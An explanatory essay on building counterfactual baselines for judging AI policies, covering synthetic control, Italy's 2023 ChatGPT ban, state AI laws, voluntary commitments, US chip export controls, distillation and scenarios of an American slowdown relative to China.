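No weight can be negative, and the weights add up to one. A computer searches for the weights that make the average most like California before 1989, judged by cigarette sales in three earlier years and by cigarette prices, income, beer consumption and the share of young people. The search gives more importance to characteristics that help predict sales. The weights then stay fixed for the years after the programme began.

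Before anyone looks at the effect, they should check the fit.

| Annual cigarette sales per person, in packs | California | Synthetic California | Average of the 38 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 127.1 | 127.0 | 132.8 |
| 1980 | 120.2 | 120.4 | 136.6 |
| 1988 | 90.1 | 91.6 | 114.2 |

The synthetic version follows California closely, while the plain average is 24 packs too high by 1988. The synthetic version matches California's income badly, but income did little to help predict sales. A long period of good fit matters because states differ in ways that nobody has measured, such as attitudes to health. Difference-in-differences accounts for these differences only if their effect stays constant over time. Under Abadie and colleagues' model, a weighted average that tracks California for many years probably shares its unmeasured traits, so it should respond similarly when the effect of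 those traits changes.

The effect in each later year is California's actual sales minus the synthetic figure. By 2000, actual sales were about 26 packs per person below the synthetic figure.

The remaining check is a set of *placebo tests*, in which the researchers pretend that each of the 38 other states passed Proposition 99 in 1988, build a synthetic version of each state in the same way, and measure the gap between the real state and the synthetic one. If many of these gaps were as large as California's, the Californian result would be weak evidence that Proposition 99 had an effect. Abadie and colleagues report that California's gap was unusually large. If all 39 states were equally likely to have the largest gap, the probability that the treated state would have it by chance is 1 in 39, or 2.6%.

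Even in this favourable case, the estimated size of the effect depends on the method. In *Synthetic Difference in Differences*, Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues (2018) estimated the same programme's average effect over the twelve years to 2000. Ordinary difference-in-differences gave a fall of 27.4 packs, synthetic control a fall of 19.8, and their own method a fall of 13.4. Their method weights the comparison states so that they run parallel to California without having to match its level, and gives more weight to the earlier years that best predict the later ones. All three methods found a fall, but the largest estimate is about twice the smallest.

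A "synthetic OpenAI" built to judge a training pause would be a weighted average of rival companies, so it couldn't score higher than the best of them. If OpenAI had the top score before the pause, no mixture of rivals could match it. Allowing a constant gap between OpenAI and the average, as Arkhangelsky and colleagues do, solves this but again requires parallel trends. There are also too few rivals. With five in the pool, OpenAI would have the largest gap between actual and synthetic scores by chance one time in six, so even the most extreme result would be weak evidence. Reducing that probability to 5% takes at least 19 comparable companies that did not pause.

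Researchers can choose the pool and the weights without seeing later outcomes, which would still be useful for AI policy because they could publish both before a law takes effect.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban about four weeks later, after OpenAI had responded. Because the ban was sudden and applied to one country, economists could use other countries as a comparison group, which is rarely possible for interventions on AI.

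*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) used the public activity of 36,358 people on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after it, stopping before Good Friday. The main outcome was whether a user produced any output on a given day, such as new code or a finished software release. About 23% of users did so on an average day.

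Overall, the ban had no clear effect on output. The estimate is a rise of 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.9 to +2.1, so the data rule out a fall of more than about 4% of normal output in that first week. Italians did close fewer "issues" (bug reports or requests for changes). The daily chance of closing one fell by 0.45 percentage points from an average of 1.4%, although this result weakens after correcting for the many outcomes tested.

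Surprisingly, people who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, whom the researchers classed as less experienced, were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the ban. The effect then shrank. Project owners also accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that took time to repair, but they can't rule out that it was simply a distraction.

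Many Italians looked for ways around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a synthetic Italy built from other EU countries. Their measure of Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, was 52 percentage points higher in Italy on the first working day and averaged 21 points higher over the week. Use of hard-to-block entry points to the anonymity network Tor rose by about 9%. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also runs on OpenAI's technology, was never banned. The study therefore estimates the effect of banning one product when some people could get around the ban, and the effect of actually losing AI help could be considerably larger.

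#### How much the answer moved

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), the first version of the study, had a very different headline result. Released in April 2023, it reported that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50% for two business days and then recovered. It covered 8,193 users and only two comparison countries. It measured output by software releases, which are rare, and the fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. Broader measures of activity in the same version showed no significant change. The 2024 paper replaces this version, but people can still quote the 50% figure to argue that AI bans are ruinous.

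The later result is not entirely stable either. The main model gives Italy and the comparison countries separate straight-line trends, which is a lot to estimate from eight days of data. Without those trends, the overall effect doubles to a rise of 1.2 points and becomes statistically significant. The gain for less experienced users barely changes, so that finding is more reliable. Placebo tests on the week before the ban and the week before Easter 2022 mostly showed no effect, as they should.

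In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied the same ban over four months, using 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal. They found that losing ChatGPT cut productivity by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. They also found that ChatGPT raised the productivity of novices, whereas in the shorter study less experienced users did better without it. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short because software projects go through cycles of design, coding and testing. That is a fair criticism, but a longer window also includes more local events, such as the 25 April public holiday, which Italy and Portugal have but France does not.

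We can learn something from the ban about how much programmers relied on ChatGPT in spring 2023 and how quickly they looked for substitutes, but much less about a long-run trend. In the interrupted time series equation, a four-week shock can reveal a jump (c) but hardly a change in slope (d). Companies might respond to a permanent ban by retraining staff, buying other tools or moving work abroad, but few would do so for a ban that might end within weeks. Multiplying the first week's effect by 52 would therefore give a poor estimate of the effect of a year-long ban. The ban also restricted the use of AI but not its development, since OpenAI could keep training models throughout.

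### State laws that reach the whole country

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all set safety rules for developers of the most advanced AI models, but they take effect on different dates. Economists often use staggered laws like these as natural experiments, comparing states that have acted with states that have not yet done so.

The tobacco study could work this way because Californians mostly buy their cigarettes in California. An AI developer trains one model and sells it in all fifty states. If SB 53 leads a company to test its models more carefully, users in Texas benefit on the same day as users in California. Suppose the rate of serious incidents falls from 10 per million users to 7 in both states, entirely because of the law. Difference-in-differences then estimates the law's effect as (7 − 10) − (7 − 10) = 0, because incidents fell equally in both states.

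If a share s of the effect spills over to the comparison states, the method recovers only 1 − s of it. For example, if a company applies nine-tenths of its Californian precautions nationwide, the law would look one-tenth as effective as it is. Abadie and colleagues assume that there is no such spillover, and they drop states that adopted similar programmes. When the same few companies comply nationwide, every state has in effect adopted the programme, so dropping such states would leave none for comparison.

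Later laws are also harder to evaluate. By the time a second state's law starts, developers may already be doing most of what it requires because of the first. An evaluation of the second law would measure only what it adds, so a small result would not mean that such laws do little. To allow for early compliance, Abadie and colleagues suggest starting the "after" period on the first date when the outcome could have changed in response, but that date is largely guesswork for a bill that spends months in a legislature.

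American policy also affects foreign developers, most obviously through the spillover from US to Chinese developers, so they are not a clean comparison group either.

State laws could still serve as natural experiments for outcomes that stay inside a state. If one state protects employees who report safety concerns and its neighbour doesn't, evaluators could compare the number of staff reports in each. They could also compare users across a state line if a company withheld a product from one state, much as they did with Italy. If a law applies only to developers above a certain revenue, evaluators could compare those just above the threshold with those just below it. *Selecting among counterfactual methods to evaluate conservation interventions*, by O'Garra, Martin and colleagues, lists this design, called regression discontinuity, among the methods for policies that depend on a threshold.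 But the design needs many cases near the threshold, and there are very few frontier AI developers anywhere.

When a policy covers everyone, evaluators have no unaffected group to compare with, but they can try to predict what would have happened without the policy. The OECD describes a study that did this with machine learning and economic theory for a British carbon tax on all fossil-fuelled power plants. Power plants have repeated the same activity for years under varying conditions, which gives a model plenty of data to learn from, but AI developers have no comparable record.

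### Companies that choose to sign

Companies that don't make safety pledges are a flawed comparison group for those that do, because each company chose whether to make one.

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, covering matters such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. Apple signed in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83.3% and Apple last with 13.3%. For securing model weights (the learned parameters that anyone would need to copy a model), the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but its company-level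 results fit only the lower figure.)

These scores measure compliance, and the effect of signing is a separate matter. The study includes no companies that stayed out and no scores from before the pledge. Even if it had found non-signatories with lower scores, the difference would have two parts:

observed difference = effect of signing on the signatories + difference that would have existed anyway

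If non-signatories scored 30% on average, the observed difference would be 23 points. But if the signatories would have scored 45% without signing, the pledge would account for only 8 of those points. The other 15 would reflect differences between the companies that signed and those that didn't.

The second part appears to be large. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the eight that signed that September. Two extra months can hardly explain the 24-point gap, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which counts as an indicator but is also ordinary marketing. Most got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either.

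The scores also depend on disclosure. A company that protects its model weights well but says nothing about it gets zero, and a pledge could raise scores by encouraging companies to publicly document practices they already had.

Researchers could do a better study by applying the same 30 indicators to documents from before July 2023, for both signatories and non-signatories, and comparing the changes. This would remove constant differences between the groups, but it would not rule out the possibility that signatories were already improving faster. Researchers could also compare, within each company, the practices named in the pledge with similar safety practices that the pledge left out. If both improved equally, the pledge probably wasn't the cause. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to report what they did, partly to make clear whether they acted differently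 than they would have anyway.

### What could be randomised

Random allocation solves the selection problem because neither the companies nor the officials decide who gets the intervention. It has to be part of the plan from the beginning, as O'Garra and colleagues point out, and it needs enough separate cases. A rough formula for comparing two percentages is:

cases needed in each group = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

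Here p is the average of the two percentages and d is the difference between them, both written as decimals. A sample of this size gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a rise from 20% to 30%, an evaluator needs 16 × 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 0.01 = 300 cases in each group. There are fewer than 600 frontier developers, but thousands of businesses that use AI, applicants for research grants and employees of AI companies.

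A regulator that can inspect only some of the businesses using AI for hiring could choose the first year's inspections at random and compare error rates between inspected and uninspected businesses a year later. If funders of safety research have more good proposals than they can afford, they could choose among them by lottery and then follow both winners and losers. An incident-reporting scheme could send different versions of its form to different companies. A laboratory's managers could give a new monitoring tool to half of the research teams. Assigning whole teams is better than assigning individuals, because colleagues share tools and habits, but the precision of the comparison then depends more on the number of teams than on the number of people.

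These trials would show whether particular parts of regulation work, but not whether regulation as a whole changes how AI develops. At present, people mostly argue about those parts without data from a comparison group.

### When interested parties choose the baseline

Forest conservation shows what can happen when money depends on a baseline. Developers of forest-protection projects sell carbon credits to companies that want to offset their emissions. The number of credits depends on how much forest would have disappeared without the project, and for years the developers made that forecast themselves. If a developer predicts the loss of 1,000 hectares and only 300 disappear, the project gets credit for saving 700. If similar unprotected forest nearby lost only 400 hectares over the same period, the project saved about 100.

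West and colleagues checked such forecasts in two studies, published in 2020 and 2023. The second compared 26 projects in six countries with synthetic controls built from unprotected forest. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and those that had reduced it did so by much less than they claimed. Some critics objected to the choice of control areas, so the exact size of the overstatement is open to dispute. The controversy over baselines caused what O'Garra and colleagues call an upheaval in the carbon market.

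The developers may have made honest mistakes. A forecast that extends deforestation from a bad decade will be too high if the whole region later improves, just as an AI forecast will be wrong if it extends a trend past a change in slope. Protected areas are also often in remote places where few people would have cut down trees anyway. But when several forecasting methods are defensible, developers have a reason to prefer the one that brings in more money, so their errors will tend to be in the same direction.

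AI companies have similar incentives. A company that wants credit for a pause benefits from claiming it would otherwise have released a much better model months earlier. One that opposes regulation benefits from an equally optimistic baseline, because it makes a rule look more harmful. Both claims rest on internal schedules that outsiders can't see. If companies filed these schedules with an independent body beforehand, they couldn't adjust them later, but they could still make them too optimistic from the start, as a forest developer can inflate a forecast. So the body would also need to check how closely each company's earlier schedules had matched its actual release dates.

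## Modelling the inputs: the case of US chip controls

An evaluator who has neither a steady trend nor an untreated case can still build a baseline from the causes of the outcome. The evaluator identifies an input that the intervention directly restricts, estimates how much of it there would have been without the intervention, and converts the difference into an effect on the outcome.

Atmospheric scientists used this method to simulate the "world avoided" by the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals. In 2009 a team led by NASA's Paul Newman assumed that production of these chemicals would have grown by 3% a year without the treaty, and fed the resulting emissions into a model of the atmosphere. By 2065 the simulated world had lost two-thirds of its ozone. The estimate of how much ozone a given amount of emissions destroys is reliable, because chemists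 have measured the reactions in laboratories and can check the model against the losses that did occur. The growth rate is less certain, since manufacturers might have found cheaper substitutes anyway. But any steady growth would eventually have caused severe losses, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact rate.

US controls on AI chips suit this method better than most AI policies because chips are physical and, in principle, countable. But the step from chип counts to model capabilities is much weaker, because nobody has measured that relationship with anything like the precision of ozone chemistry.

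### Four years of controls with gaps

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the first rules on 7 October 2022. The rules still allowed Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to sell China slightly modified versions, the A800 and H800. According to Lennart Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, these chips enabled the rise of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A year after the first rules, BIS began judging chips by performance density instead of how fast they exchange data, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains.

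The 2023 rules also barred exports to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that the rules did not expressly cover renting chips. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could therefore rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 took some limited steps against this, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026), but in May BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

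In January 2026 BIS loosened the controls. It stopped refusing licences by default for Nvidia's H200, a chip just below the frontier, and began to consider each application on its merits (Institute for Security and Technology, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, 2026).

On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule on rented compute. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives companies based in China, or owned from there, more computing power than about 760 Nvidia H100s provide. The H100 is a 2023 chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that existing arrangements have a 90-day transition period, and that shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will need licences too.

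"Without the controls" could therefore mean a world in which the US never restricted chips, one in which it strictly enforced the 2023 rules, or one in which it didn't add the November rule. BIS has complicated the last baseline by claiming that the rentals were illegal all along. If so, the new rule only enforces an old one, and part of its effect comes from the decision to start enforcing.

### From a compute gap to a lag in months

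The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has tried to estimate how many months China's shortage of compute sets it back. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, explains the reasoning in an article on what Chinese developers would do if American ones slowed down. The leading US developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, the US developers should be about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months for China, leaving a gap of 6.5 months. This is close to the average lag of seven months that Epoch AI has observed since 2023.

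*Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American developers now spend more than half of their computing resources on reinforcement learning and related techniques, according to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A follower can skip that work by collecting the stronger model's finished solutions and training on them. In one experiment, a small DeepSeek model learned from 800,000 examples produced by the company's most powerful model, and its score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Anthropic has reported that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

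#### What growth rate the 13 months implies

The step from 16-fold to 13 months depends on how fast *effective compute* grows. Effective compute is the amount of computing power multiplied by the gains from better methods. If it grows g-fold a year, then:

lag in months = 12 × ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(g)

The leader's effective compute would have to grow about 13-fold a year (g = 16^(12/13) ≈ 13) for a 16-fold advantage to equal a 13-month lead.

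That is plausible. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that training compute was growing four to five times a year and that better methods added a gain of about three times a year, which together make 12 to 15 times a year. But other published estimates of the gain from better methods are far higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that once someone has reached a given level of capability, the compute needed to reach it falls 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the analyst averages across levels. The table shows what a 16-fold compute advantage would be worth at each rate if compute grows 4.5-fold a year.

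| Yearly gain from better methods | Growth in effective compute | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|
| None that the follower can use before its own lag has passed | 4.5-fold | 22 months |
| About 3-fold | 13-fold | 13 months |
| 16-fold | 72-fold | 8 months |
| 60-fold | 270-fold | 6 months |

In the top row, new methods reach Chinese developers with the same delay as everything else, while in the other rows they arrive immediately. The 13-month figure may therefore already reflect the free spread of ideas between the US and China, and an evaluator who subtracts more months for that spread would count it twice.

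The bottom rows would leave almost nothing for distillation to recover, but they probably include some distillation already, because later developers can match an old frontier model with fewer resources partly by training on its outputs. MIRI's rates therefore can't show that distillation is unimportant, and combining them with a separate estimate of what distillation adds could double-count its effect.

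Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some assumptions could change estimates of software progress nearly tenfold. It also suggests that many of the measured gains come from a few methods that work better at larger scale. If so, developers with little compute benefit less from the same ideas, and China's compute shortage should set it back by more than 13 months.

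#### How many chips does each side have?

The 16-fold ratio is uncertain too. A Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security gives the US 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, a ratio of only 5.3. At 13-fold annual growth, that implies a lag of about eight months, while Heim's 2025 figure of roughly ten to one implies about 11. These sources measure different things, since much of America's compute belongs to companies that don't train frontier models. The ratio between developers better predicts a lag in models, but it is harder to check from outside.

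Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Even if the other two-thirds were known exactly, the high estimate would make China's total 1.8 times as large as the low one would. That difference equals nearly three months of growth at 13-fold a year.

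#### Why the match proves little

The chain's result, 13 minus 6.5, is close to the observed lag of seven months, but this is a weak test because the observed lag only constrains the difference between the two numbers. A compute disadvantage worth eight months with one month recovered would fit just as well, as would 22 months with 15 recovered. To tell these apart, an evaluator needs separate evidence on distillation, which ChinaTalk describes as scarce. Part of that evidence comes from DeepSeek's experiments distilling its own model, to which it had full access. A company that has to extract answers from a competitor's model through disguised accounts might gain much less.

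The Hindustan Times article seems to offer support, quoting an estimate by Saif Khan that the gap could almost double without distillation. But Khan also co-wrote an IFP report on automated AI research, so his estimate may not be independent.

The observed lag is also uncertain. Epoch AI's seven-month average covers gaps of four to 14 months. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated that K3 lagged by about one and a half months on the Artificial Analysis index, which favours everyday software tasks, and by 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary ECI score. A joint US-UK government assessment put K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

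scaling01 also looks forward and asks when Chinese models will reach the level of the best American model. On the ECI trend, they would match Claude Mythos Preview 11 months after its release. This forward gap is longer partly because Mythos Preview was well ahead of the American models nearest to K3. It is also a forecast, so it depends on what both countries do next.

Sources disagree even on whether the gap between US and Chinese models is widening. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind leading US models and found that the gap was widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that the Artificial Analysis index shows a steady gap. ChinaTalk would add two months to any lag based on release dates, because US developers keep their best models in-house for longer than Chinese developers do.

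### Months of compute delay

The November rule is easier to model than the whole set of controls because it targets one source of compute. In a separate article, ChinaTalk estimates the rule's effect in "months of compute delay", meaning the delay in reaching a given amount of compute rather than a given capability. The model includes only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, because frontier training needs large clusters.

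ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of all Chinese compute and a third of what can train the most advanced models, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. In April, it put the share of all compute at more than a third. The newer figure comes from a new model, and the size of the revision shows how little anyone can observe directly.

How much of this rented compute the rule actually stops depends on three things:

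- scope, the share of rentals that the rule legally covers
- approvals, the share of covered rentals that BIS licenses anyway
- leakage, the share of forbidden rentals that continue through intermediaries

In the simplest version, the share of rentals the rule stops is scope × (1 − approvals) × (1 − leakage). According to ChinaTalk, each ten percentage points stopped will set China's frontier compute back by slightly over a month as of the end of 2028. Suppose the rule covers 95% of rentals, BIS approves 10% of those and 20% of the rest leak. The rule then stops 68% of rentals, which causes a delay of seven or eight months. With 60% coverage, 30% approvals and 50% leakage, it stops 21%, and the delay is a little over two months.

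This share is the largest unknown in ChinaTalk's model and accounts for about half the spread in its results. The uncertainty comes much more from how officials will apply the rule than from its text, which covers nearly all the large rentals ChinaTalk can identify. BIS will review applications case by case and has not said what it will consider. It also exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses which video to show next. The company behind the two largest data centres in ChinaTalk's Malaysian sample gets 69% of its revenue from a customer that is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If BIS lets such a customer classify most of its chips as recommending videos, the rule could fail to restrict much of the compute it targets.

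Leakage is already a known problem. US authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, an intermediary that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The rule also doesn't cover data centres inside the US, so a Chinese company could try renting in Virginia, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.

A delay in compute causes a shorter delay in capability, because methods keep improving while developers wait for chips. If the rule stopped every rental, ChinaTalk's rate would imply a compute delay of more than ten months by the end of 2028. But on November's figures, China would lose a third of its frontier-usable compute, and at 13-fold growth in effective compute, that loss would delay capability by about two months. If distillation recovered half of the loss, the lag would grow by only about one month. Both capability estimates would be higher if Chinese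 firms had planned to rent a growing share of their compute, but it would still be misleading to read a ten-month compute delay as ten months of AI progress.

### What China would have had without the controls

IFP's chain explains China's lag by its shortage of compute, but it doesn't show how much of that shortage the controls caused. To estimate that, an evaluator needs the ratio that would have existed without them. The table converts three ratios into lags at 13-fold growth, before any distillation.

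| US compute relative to China's | What it represents | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 1 | Only the chips each country makes | 18 months |
| 16 to 1 | IFP's estimate for developers | 13 months |
| 4 to 1 | An invented case without controls | 6.5 months |

The 50 comes from 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. It gives a rough idea of the effect of airtight controls, which would leave China with only its own chips. If 4 to 1 is the right ratio without controls, the controls would have added 6.5 months to the lag before accounting for distillation, or about three months if distillation closes half the gap both with and without controls.

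Some of that would be a gain for the US instead of a delay for China. American customers are short of chips, so they buy the ones that China can't. If the same total number of chips were split 4 to 1 instead of 16 to 1, US developers would have 15% less compute and be about three weeks further behind. Someone who wants China to fall behind will count those three weeks as a benefit of the controls, but someone who wants AI as a whole to develop more slowly should count them as a drawback.

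#### The case that China would be far better supplied

The best evidence for this baseline is what Chinese companies say and do when they try to get chips. In July 2026 comments leaked from a talk that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, gave to investors. He said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. He expected Huawei's lack of capacity to last at least three years. Liang had some reason to blame suppliers, since he was asking investors for patience, but he had no obvious reason to help American officials defend their policy.

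ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Southeast Asia, and BIS returned the applications without acting on them. ChinaTalk calculates that approval would have added about as much compute as China's entire rented pool. The applications are unusually direct evidence about a counterfactual, because the companies stated how many chips they wanted before they knew BIS's response. The number may still be too high, since buyers who expect rationing often ask for more than they need.

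Chinese production could not have filled the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Some of Huawei's earlier output wasn't made in China. Heim reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, produced about three million chip dies for Huawei through a proxy company, in breach of the controls. That was enough for the equivalent of about a million H100s.

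Money would have limited Chinese purchases even in an open market. In written testimony to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Chan attributes the shortage, especially at start-ups, to both export controls and limited capital. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Large firms such as Alibaba can pay for chips with money from their other businesses, but a baseline in which China matches American spending on chips is not believable. The revenue gap is partly an effect of the controls, though, because more compute would have helped these firms earn more.

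#### The case that the controls backfired

Critics propose a baseline in which Chinese companies, free to buy from Nvidia, would have put less effort into domestic chips and methods that use less computing power. Even Transformer, which supports the controls, accepts that they speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. It argues that this will take years, and that those years are the ones that matter.

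In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones and claimed to have trained it for $6 million, when American companies were spending tens of millions. Critics of the chip controls often cite this as proof that the controls failed, but DeepSeek had used chips that the 2022 rules failed to cover, so its success is little evidence of how a Chinese developer would fare under controls without that gap. DeepSeek's methods support the critics better. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* credits Chinese developers with leading the world in research on efficient models, and a shortage of chips is an obvious reason to do such research.

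This argument has two limits. First, ChinaTalk notes that efficient methods spread to American developers, who can use them on far more chips. If the controls did lead to better methods, they may have sped up AI everywhere while doing little to reduce China's lag. Second, a shortage of chips makes research harder, because testing ideas takes compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* finds that developers with little compute can imitate breakthroughs quickly, but suggests that this is probably not enough to close the gap. Academics, for example, nearly reproduced the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months.

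Distillation may be partly a response to the controls. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that shortages of chips and good data led some Chinese developers to copy Claude instead of building their own infrastructure. With plenty of chips, they might have copied less. The estimate of "about three months" above assumes that removing the controls would leave distillation unchanged. If developers would have distilled less, the controls' true effect on the lag is smaller.

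The claim about domestic chips also depends on which controls the critics would remove. Restrictions on chip sales give Huawei customers who would rather buy from Nvidia. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment and memory hold Huawei back, and the ones on the most advanced machines date from before 2022. Huawei would probably be weaker without the sales controls, but it might be stronger if the equipment and memory controls were removed too.

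#### What Beijing's refusal shows

When the US approved sales of the H200 in January 2026, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it to protect the domestic chip industry, according to 80,000 Hours. This undermines baselines that assume Chinese companies get every chip the US allows. The Chinese government can impose its own limit, and US policy then makes no difference to purchases above that limit.

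The episode is much weaker evidence about what would have happened if the controls had never existed. By 2026 Beijing had spent more than three years learning that Washington could cut off its supply, and China had a chip industry that owed part of its market to the restrictions. A government without that experience might have let its companies buy freely. The episode shows the effect of lifting controls late, which may not be the reverse of the effect of imposing them. Beijing's policy also did not end demand, since Chinese companies kept buying graphics cards that fall just under the American limits and renting compute abroad.

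#### Early signs from the November rule

Within weeks of the new rule, Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, reportedly delayed its planned releases because it had less access to advanced chips. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* attributes this to Reuters, and cites a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. The spare capacity is good evidence for the first link in the chain, because it suggests that Chinese tenants have left and nobody has replaced them yet. A delayed release is closer to the outcome that matters, but companies also miss deadlines for ordinary reasons and can use a shortage of American chips as an excuse.

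Some of the effect came before the rule. In early November, Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after US officials raised concerns. An evaluator who took the "before" measurement on 15 November would miss this cancellation.

Tom's Hardware also reports that Chinese models, three to six months behind in September, could fall up to nine months behind. But Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation at almost the same time, and says early evidence suggests they cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. If the lag does grow to nine months, the chip rule and the new defences could both be responsible. The chip rule by itself might add only a month or two, so most of the increase would probably have another cause. The defences may not last, however. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone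 are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil.

### What Chinese developers would do if American ones slowed

Opponents of slowing AI development often use a simple baseline in which Chinese developers continue at the same speed whatever American developers do. On this baseline, the US could pause for about half a year before losing a lead of six or seven months. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei relying on a version of this baseline when he writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead.

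But if Chinese developers learn from American models, their baseline depends on what Americans release. The Hindustan Times article compares China to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. ChinaTalk uses the comparison of a cyclist riding in another's slipstream and calls the effect "drafting", which includes distillation, buying older training data at a discount, reading American research and stealing secrets.

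A small model shows how much this matters. It measures distances in months of progress at today's American pace. It assumes that Chinese developers working alone would be 13 months behind and would keep improving at today's pace, and that drafting always closes half the gap between where they would be alone and the American frontier. The American lead today is then 6.5 months, and the table shows the lead after one year.

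| American pace during the year | Lead if China's path is fixed | Lead if China drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 0.5 months | 3.5 months |
| Complete stop | China ahead by 5.5 months | 0.5 months |

If US developers worked at half pace for a year, they would make six months of progress instead of 12. China would narrow the gap by six months on the fixed path, but by only three with drafting, because its developers would have less new American work to copy. If US developers stopped completely, China would catch up after 6.5 months on the fixed path and after 13 months with drafting.

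The model assumes that China's solitary path would continue unchanged, which favours the case for slowing down, because investors and researchers might flood into Chinese AI if they saw a chance to win. Developers who can no longer rely on copying may also learn to lead. Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, reportedly because copying Claude can close the gap but makes it hard to overtake. The same assumption may also bias the model against slowing down, since the solitary path probably relies on some American ideas and would slow down if those ideas came more slowly.

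#### Holding models back

The result changes if American developers keep working at full speed but hold each model back for six more months of safety testing. Under the same modelling assumptions, Chinese developers then learn from public models that are six months old. They settle 9.5 months behind the best American models, compared with 6.5 before, but only 3.5 months behind the best public ones. China's measured lag would therefore shrink by three months while its true lag grew by three. Newspapers would report that China was catching up because of American caution, and the ECI, which uses release dates, would appear to confirm it.

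ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion qualitatively, arguing that release delays would probably preserve the true gap and might widen it. This assumes that companies can keep their secrets, but holding a finished model for six months gives thieves six more months in which it is worth stealing.

#### Restricting compute or automated research

ChinaTalk's other scenario limits what American developers can use, such as compute or AI systems that do AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, giving up half their compute would set American developers back a little over three months, before accounting for China having less to copy. That delay would happen once, whereas a cap that stopped American compute from growing would set them back further each year. "Restricting compute" could therefore mean either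 a modest setback or the end of the lead.

Ordinary safety rules would have a tiny effect by comparison. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. If they took up 2% of developers' compute, the setback would be about three days.

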